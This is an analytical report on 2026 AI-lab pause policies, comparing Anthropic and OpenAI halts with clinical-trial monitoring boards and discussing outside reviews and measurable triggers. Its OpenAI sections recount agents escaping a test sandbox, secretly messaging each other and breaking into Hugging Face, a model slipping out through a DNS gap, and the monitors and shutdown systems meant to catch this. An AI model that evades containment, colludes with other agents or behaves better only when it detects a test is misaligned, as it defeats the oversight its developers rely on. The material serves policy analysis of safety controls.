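The dispute resumed in October 2026 in a public exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises. Calvin listed the policy's third version among the company's failings because it gave up any commitment to slow down alone when the company could not show that its models were safe. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay in releasing its Mythos model. The delay suggests that a company can hold back a product without a rule that forces it to. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepted that such steps had been expensive but thought that other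 considerations had forced the company to take several of them.

GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, took a middle position in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the roadmap and risk reports as gains in transparency, but noted that both depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep, and thought the net effect would depend on how Anthropic and its rivals behaved.

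Anthropic's arguments about ambiguous tests and rigid lists of safeguards are good reasons to let people judge whether a threshold has been crossed and which protections are adequate, but not to give up the pause. A company could still promise to stop whenever its own best judgment, checked by outsiders, was that it could not contain the risk. Only the argument about competitors is a reason not to make that promise, and any developer can use that argument. If they all do, nobody stops, even if each of them would prefer that everyone did. The commitments that depend on competitors are an attempt to avoid this outcome, but they require a company to know a good deal about its rivals' private safeguards.

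Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, conceded that the early scepticism about the reports had been mistaken. The August 2026 report disclosed several embarrassing problems, including a training run that had directly rewarded misaligned behaviour and a case in which AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Nobody had set thresholds for these problems, so thresholds would not have revealed them.

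### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic worried most about risks within the company, where models with access to important systems might sabotage research, distort safety tests or influence the training of their successors.

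Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that serious undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other restrictions would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims are wrong.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

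The last of these doubts is about statistical power. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and that a company's checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks catch 95% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.6%. If they catch only half, the chance falls to about 5%. A reader of a reassuring report therefore needs to know how sensitive the checks were, and METR was not satisfied that Anthropic's were the more sensitive kind.

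METR's main reason for agreement, that the models are not yet capable of sabotage, also weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic keeps training more capable models. Evidence of good monitoring or reliable alignment would have carried over better to the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues were reviewing the models as they were more than three months earlier.

They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring, one of its safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, because describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. For the same reason, withheld details about safeguards will often be unfavourable.

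METR's earlier reviews had found similar weaknesses. In March, METR (2026) examined the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the sensitivity of its tests for misalignment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence persuaded it that the models were not capable enough to be dangerous in this way. After both reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public text, so outside criticism had some effect on what the company published.

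### How METR differs from a monitoring board

METR and a monitoring board each advise a company that makes the final decision. As the table shows, they have little else in common. The table also includes a second METR project, published in November 2026, for which Anthropic gave wider access.

| | Monitoring board | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Results by treatment group, hidden from the sponsor | Anthropic's internal risk report | Private report, scores of unreleased models, interviews with staff |
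| Timing | Before the sponsor decides | Over three months after the date the report covers | Within days of the end of its access |
| Result | Private advice to continue, change or stop | Public opinion on the company's reasoning | Public opinion on the pace of research |
| Company's control over publication | Board's discussions are confidential | Could veto or redact; did neither | Could redact, and did |

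In a blinded trial, the board sees the evidence before the sponsor does, so the sponsor cannot shape it before the board judges it. Anthropic, by contrast, sees everything first, decides what to test and writes the report. In October the reviewers worked only from that report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could criticise the analysis but had little chance of finding anything Anthropic had overlooked or left out.

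The timing of a review matters as much, because a board meets while the trial is running and its advice can change what happens to the next patient. Under the scaling policy, outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the company's directors receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive may already have approved it. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the directors consider the report, and that it may later require this. Until then, any serious danger a reviewer found would usually be in a model already in use.

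METR does have one power that boards lack, which is to speak in public. A sponsor can reject a board's advice, and patients and doctors may not find out for years. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would have had to use its veto to suppress the review or answer it in front of customers, employees and lawmakers. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR made minor changes to its wording and methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed none of its conclusions.

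Anthropic then gave up the veto for later work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's review, announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and the company cannot block its conclusions.

Some critics think this changes little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR is too small for the job and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that some of those people have desks in the building where it works. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The scaling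 policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, but it defines close relationships as those with family, romantic partners and people who live together. The FDA's draft guidance on boards is stricter in one respect, since it also excludes people with strong views on the treatment.

Monitoring boards are not wholly independent of sponsors either, but they work within a system that sponsors do not control, and the FDA can ask for the boards' minutes. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would break its own public commitment and damage its reputation. The strength of that restraint depends on how much the company stands to lose from an unwelcome finding.

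### A threshold that may already have been crossed

The November work tested the one threshold on which compulsory outside review and the remaining commitments to delay depend. Under the policy, the pace of AI progress has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. Making each researcher twice as productive would not be enough to double the pace, since experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

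Anthropic has found this hard to define. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities. Version 3.4 excluded a case that the earlier wording had left open. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools kept it at the old pace, the tools would have doubled the speed of research but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates, and a steady pace need not lead to that. The change took effect one week before the date the August report covers. Anthropic disclosed it in the report, but a trial sponsor that redefined its main outcome a week before an interim analysis would face hard questions even with a good explanation.

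METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

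A second study examined the same question as of October. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 times nor 3 times as fast would have surprised them. One analysis of benchmark scores put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed.

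These figures do not show that Anthropic crossed the policy's formal threshold. METR measured the increase from a different starting period, and slow progress before late 2025 may have made the later pace look more impressive. But Anthropic does not say how sure it must be that the threshold has been crossed. A trial's plan sets both the size of effect that matters and the strength of evidence needed to act on it, whereas the scaling policy sets only the size, a doubling, and leaves Anthropic to "determine" whether it has happened. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval that extends well to either side of two, an honest assessor could decide that the pace had doubled or that it had not.

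Karnofsky's concern about pressure therefore still applies under the new policy, though the stakes are lower. A finding that the threshold has been crossed is no longer enough to force Anthropic to stop, but it can make outside review compulsory and bring the commitments to delay into effect. The harm from a convenient answer has been limited so far because METR was already reviewing the reports by agreement.

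The wider access did not let the public check METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. A clinical trial's monitoring board also keeps its evidence secret, but only until the trial ends, when the sponsor can publish the results without harming the trial. Anthropic's reason for secrecy lasts as long as its competitors could learn from the redacted details.

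## OpenAI's pauses in 2026: a threshold, an incident and a decision

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI's written policy still called for a halt if a model became dangerous enough. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its work on its most advanced models five times. Only one of these halts was triggered by the policy's danger threshold. Managers chose the other four, mostly in response to events the threshold did not cover. In July, models taking a test broke into another company's systems, and in September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access.

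### What the "Critical" level required

The policy in force that summer was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision of a 2023 document. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

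A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in two ways. One is to find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's prescribed response is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework lists security controls for High models in detail but has no such list for Critical ones, so the halt would last until OpenAI finished writing its own rules. A separate clause still requires adequate safeguards to be in place, but OpenAI judges whether they are adequate. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

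OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its automated tests have preset scores that indicate a possible crossing, much like a stopping boundary. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for more research before making a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting the group. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse that decision.

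Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its public statements of August and September 2026. Even when the clause is not invoked, the advisory group considers rivals' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI's precautions can achieve less if the same danger already exists elsewhere.

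### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment cut off from the internet. The models got out, entered some of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation by METR (2026), about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

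OpenAI's security staff began responding on 5 July, the day after an internal service that the agents had misused became unstable and stopped. This date comes from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

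No written trigger required this halt. The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High rather than Critical. The other, an internal research model of similar size, did most of the damage. The closest clause calls for a review of OpenAI's safeguards, not a halt, when the company has evidence that they are not working.

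Managers acted quickly once they knew about the break-in, but they could have known earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that signs had appeared well before the attack. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounted that OpenAI staff told a security conference the agents had been leaving each other notes for months. The company had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest, so managers could not use their discretion on evidence that nobody was looking at.

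### Astra and the August halts

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. Managers had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

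This is the only halt that the threshold triggered. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, so OpenAI did not have to wait for proof. But it did less than "halt further development", because Astra work that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI could argue that it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical and that it was already writing the missing security requirements, but its announcement did not make either argument explicitly.

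Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed two more halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Both concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

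OpenAI has given several accounts of why it paused. In the August statement it cited both the break-in and the Astra finding. According to Forlini, it told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was a way to harden its training systems.

The timing suggests that the break-in mattered more. OpenAI did not publish the dates of the two-week pause, but by 18 August it was describing the pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, before managers had reached their conclusion about Astra. They may already have seen some worrying test results, since the evaluations took several days.

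OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a discretionary trigger, writing that the company had always said it would act if it "felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

The table sets out the five halts.

| Work halted | Reason | Work that continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
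| July: frontier models on research computers that could run code or reach the internet | Break-in; managers' choice | Runs without such tools | Case-by-case review under new controls |
| From 7 August: Astra work below the new security standard | Critical capability not ruled out; framework required extra safeguards | Astra work that met the standard | Move to a secure environment |
| Two weeks, dates unpublished: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Mainly the break-in; managers' choice | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
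| Until 28 August: the largest reinforcement learning run | Break-in and Astra finding; managers' choice | Smaller-scale training and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October: training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Model reached the internet; managers' choice | Work with less capable models | Validated fixes and more attempts to break them |

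As worded, the two-week pause applied only to models intended for release, so it did not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI planned to keep internal. The separate July halt did cover that model whenever it could run code or use internet tools.

OpenAI did not name the people who made these decisions. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate had the final say. The three August and September statements on Astra and the pauses do not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a review by the board's safety committee. If those bodies were involved, the public cannot tell whether they argued for a longer pause, a shorter one or none.

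### Restarting the largest run

OpenAI said on 18 August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before it started the largest run. It would first train and test models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It did not say what result would be good enough, and it started the run ten days later.

OpenAI published the evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company now classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold.

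The evidence of danger was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known security flaws. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also got through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. The definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether these examples were enough.

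Some of the evidence of safety came from giving models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in. OpenAI watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests written to get past its defences, compared with 59% for Sol.

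These are large improvements, but a score of zero is weak evidence if it comes from few tests. Zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that tried to break out in 3% of difficult tasks would do so often in a training run with many thousands of them. A model might also recognise a trap and behave better than it otherwise would, which the framework lists as a problem for OpenAI to study.

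When a regulator puts a drug trial on hold, the sponsor cannot restart it until the regulator lifts the hold. FDA put such a hold on prevention trials of celecoxib in 2004. OpenAI itself set the conditions for resuming, collected the evidence and decided that it had met the conditions.

### The September escape

On 20 September an internal research model was training on a task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to numerical addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should then have stopped the run failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone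 stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. It announced the suspension about five days after the escape. Work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which people or models try to get past the defences. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of its network. It decided to start a new training run with more alignment work rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

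A written rule already called for stopping a run in such circumstances if the alert was serious enough, but no published rule called for an 11-day halt across the company's most advanced work. The wider halt made sense because other runs might have been exposed to the same gap, and stopping one model would not have closed it.

OpenAI published a fuller account of the new defences on 23 October, three weeks after work had resumed. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models' findings included ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one) and new routes to the internet. The same day, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access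 during training.

### Alerts, halt orders and automatic stops

The rules closest to a mechanical trigger apply to single jobs rather than whole models. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.

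If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule covered reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. It also covered all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

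The important part of this rule is that teams must pause a job unless they can show that the alert is false. Suppose that 5 of 100 top-priority alerts are real. In half an hour, the teams clear 80 of the 95 false alarms, confirm 3 of the 5 real ones, and remain unsure about 17. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause 20 jobs, including all 5 dangerous ones. If they paused only after confirming a danger, they would interrupt 3 jobs and leave 2 dangerous ones running. OpenAI's rule stops those 2 as well, but it also interrupts 15 jobs needlessly.

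That is a sensible trade-off when a pause delays one job by a few hours. Stopping a drug trial over a possible harm is a bigger sacrifice, because a stopped trial is much harder to restart.

The rule still depends on people. On 20 September a person responded within minutes, but the run continued for five times the 30 minutes allowed for a top-priority alert. OpenAI's published account, as TechSpot and 日本時事新聞 report it, does not specify whether the alert had that priority or why nobody stopped the run sooner.

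OpenAI has since automated more of the process. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. If monitoring detects during research that a model has reached the internet, the system now automatically stops the job and pages security staff. This mechanical trigger is easier to apply than the Critical threshold, because an offline job that contacts the internet has plainly broken a rule, while a test score has to be interpreted.

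A central system connects all the research jobs that run models. When someone decides to stop one, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This works even if researchers haven't built an off switch into their own programs. The delay occurs because computers briefly store their permission to run a model instead of checking it continuously. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

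The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If the teams use their full half hour to investigate an alert, the decision takes about 50 times as long as the stop. A faster stop would have helped on 20 September if the delay came from the failed shutdown, but not if it came from people deciding what to do. If Control Room fails, however, frontier models' output stops without an order.

Speed matters because people cannot read everything that models do in training. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An attempt to break out could be over before anyone read the log.

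The larger decisions remain discretionary. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. During the September pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation.

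### Acting before the threshold was confirmed

OpenAI treated its own doubt as a reason to slow down. If it had acted only on confirmed crossings of its threshold, it would have done nothing after the break-in and nothing about Astra until 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. Anthropic had also acted on doubt with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but it responded by adding safeguards. OpenAI also stopped work, which it said caused great cost and delay.

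The break-in also shows why a list of thresholds would not have been enough. The framework's High level includes a warning about models that could get past isolation and monitoring. But the planners tied the halt to a higher level of ability, which the models that broke out had not reached. Like ADAPT's investigators, the managers had to act on a danger that no boundary covered.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. The pause also bears on Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would put a careful developer at too great a disadvantage. Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI stopped while its main rival carried on. But the pause was short and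 partial, and an indefinite one would have put OpenAI at a far greater disadvantage.

### Writing and judging its own rule

In the less flattering account, OpenAI developed the standard that was supposed to end the halt while it had a valuable model waiting for it. The company had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may have been at that level, it said that it would revise the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of it dated from 2023. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the old framework on 1 September, and was still working on a framework to codify its new practices on 28 September.

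Veru raised a similar suspicion when it moved a boundary in its sabizabulin trial shortly before a result crossed it. By contrast, the changes OpenAI has described made its rules stricter, requiring more isolation, monitoring and evidence than before. But a company that can tighten its rules during a case can also loosen them, and under the framework, the managers who decide whether to continue also decide on changes to the rules.

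Those managers were under commercial pressure. Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that their approaches to safety could put their next models on different schedules. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the pause was a genuine effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and might keep more researchers from leaving. But he also told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

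Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, helped explain the break-in. OpenAI gave them data, and both published their own reports. Neither served as a monitoring board, which would have advised on whether to restart before the company decided.

The September escape, 23 days after the largest run began, is the best available evidence on whether OpenAI restarted too soon. In August the company had said it designed its new controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself open a route to the internet, yet a single gap in DNS filtering seems to have been enough. The strictest controls applied to Astra and to cyber-related work, so a search task on another model may have fallen outside them. If so, the controls may have worked where OpenAI applied them, and its mistake was applying them too narrowly.

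Outsiders can't settle this from what OpenAI has published. When each pause began, OpenAI could have listed the conditions for resuming, including which jobs had to meet them and what test results would count as a pass. It would still have been free to stop for any reason, and outsiders could have checked whether it restarted on those terms.

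## Automatic triggers: proposals, laws and the risk of gamed measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own thresholds, judged whether their models had crossed them and decided what to do next. Advocates of mechanical triggers want to take at least some of this control away from developers by tying a halt to something outsiders can measure. They have proposed using the length of the tasks a model can complete, a failed safety test, or the computing power used in training. Laws in California and the European Union also set numerical thresholds, but a developer that crosses one must assess and report risks, and can usually decide for itself whether to stop.

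### A halt at a two-month time horizon

In June 2026 a critic of OpenAI's safety framework proposed replacing its Critical threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI complete a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The critic objected that OpenAI had not published a test for a superhuman scientist or defined "a generation" or "several months". The speed condition would also take effect late, since six months at five times the 2024 pace would give OpenAI two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress before it had to stop.

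The critic proposes instead to halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months is about how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The critic conceded that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but cared more about committing to a concrete number in advance.

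A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do by how long the task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time *t*:

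chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ]

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. A model at the two-month line would then complete half of the two-month tasks and four out of five tasks that take a person about four working days.

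"Two months" could mean two months of full-time work, about 333 hours, or two calendar months, about 1,460 hours, and a binding rule would have to specify which. The comparison with a researcher writing a paper suggests working time. But the critic expected the trigger to be roughly two years away, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months, and that forecast fits calendar time better. Starting from 16 hours, the most METR could reliably measure that spring, the horizon would reach 333 hours in about 15 months and 1,460 hours in about 23.

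The horizon has grown quickly since then and become harder to measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR published results that included longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 333 hours around October 2027 and 1,460 hours in mid-2028.

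Either date might be too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI systems will be good enough sometime in 2027 that a developer would rather have them than the best human researchers working without AI. A halt in October 2027 could come after the event it was meant to prevent.

### Saturated tests and wide margins

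METR can measure a model's horizon only with tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model completes nearly everything, the data show only that its horizon is beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate a number from the fitted curve. To test for a two-month horizon, METR would need tasks that take people two months or more. Timing two experts on each of 50 such tasks would take over 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. Even if all the experts worked at once, the horizon would grow by almost half by the time they finished.

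When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to use estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too.

The rule therefore needs a default for when a test is saturated, meaning that the best models are too capable for it to measure. If the independent body treats a missing answer as "not crossed", development continues just when models have exceeded the test's range. Treating it as "crossed" means that a shortage of long tasks can halt the industry. In May, when METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, this second default would have stopped development of the best models at about a twentieth of the intended limit. OpenAI's security teams pause a job when they cannot show that an alert is false, but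 that interrupts only one job for a few hours.

A similar problem arises when an estimate's confidence interval includes the threshold. The table shows when three versions of the rule would trigger a halt if the threshold is 333 hours and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. Future estimates are assumed to be as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 5.5 times the estimate.

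| Halt when this passes 333 hours | Central estimate at that point | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 61 hours | January 2027 |
| Central estimate | 333 hours | October 2027 |
| Lower end of the interval | 750 hours | February 2028 |

The earliest halt comes more than a year before the latest, although all three versions use the same line and the same data. Trial statisticians avoid much of this difficulty because noisy data produce a smaller Z-value. A limit in hours doesn't allow for noise unless its planners build that in. Monitoring boards usually need less proof of harm than of benefit, and on that principle the halt should come before the central estimate reaches the line. Planners must judge how much earlier based on how much harm a false alarm would do.

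A calculation error can also set off a trigger. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. A rule with a 13-hour threshold would have halted development in February and allowed it to resume in March.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error of that size would make a halt come about four months too early or too late. METR also discards failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and accounting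 for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for models at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to go from week-long to two-month tasks, so any date for the trigger is a rough guide.

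Even an exact measurement could give a false alarm, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can usually check, while much research has neither. The author and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If a gap of that size persisted, a model at the two-month line would be 80% reliable only on real tasks of about an hour. It would make little sense to pause at that point on the grounds that AI could do a researcher's job. The risk of AI breaking into computers might still justify a pause, since that work also has a checkable result.

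The independent body would need more power than any evaluator has now. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, but a halt to development has to cover unreleased models. As of its May update, METR also had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR (2026) did test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. The work was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and the June proposal would require that kind of check.

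### Coordinated pausing after a failed test

If one developer pauses, its rivals can carry on, which was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. An earlier paper, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), addressed this problem by proposing that all developers stop related work when one of them gets a dangerous result.

Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the training and release of that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the result, from the first developer or through a shared auditor, and pause their own similar work. The first developer then isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

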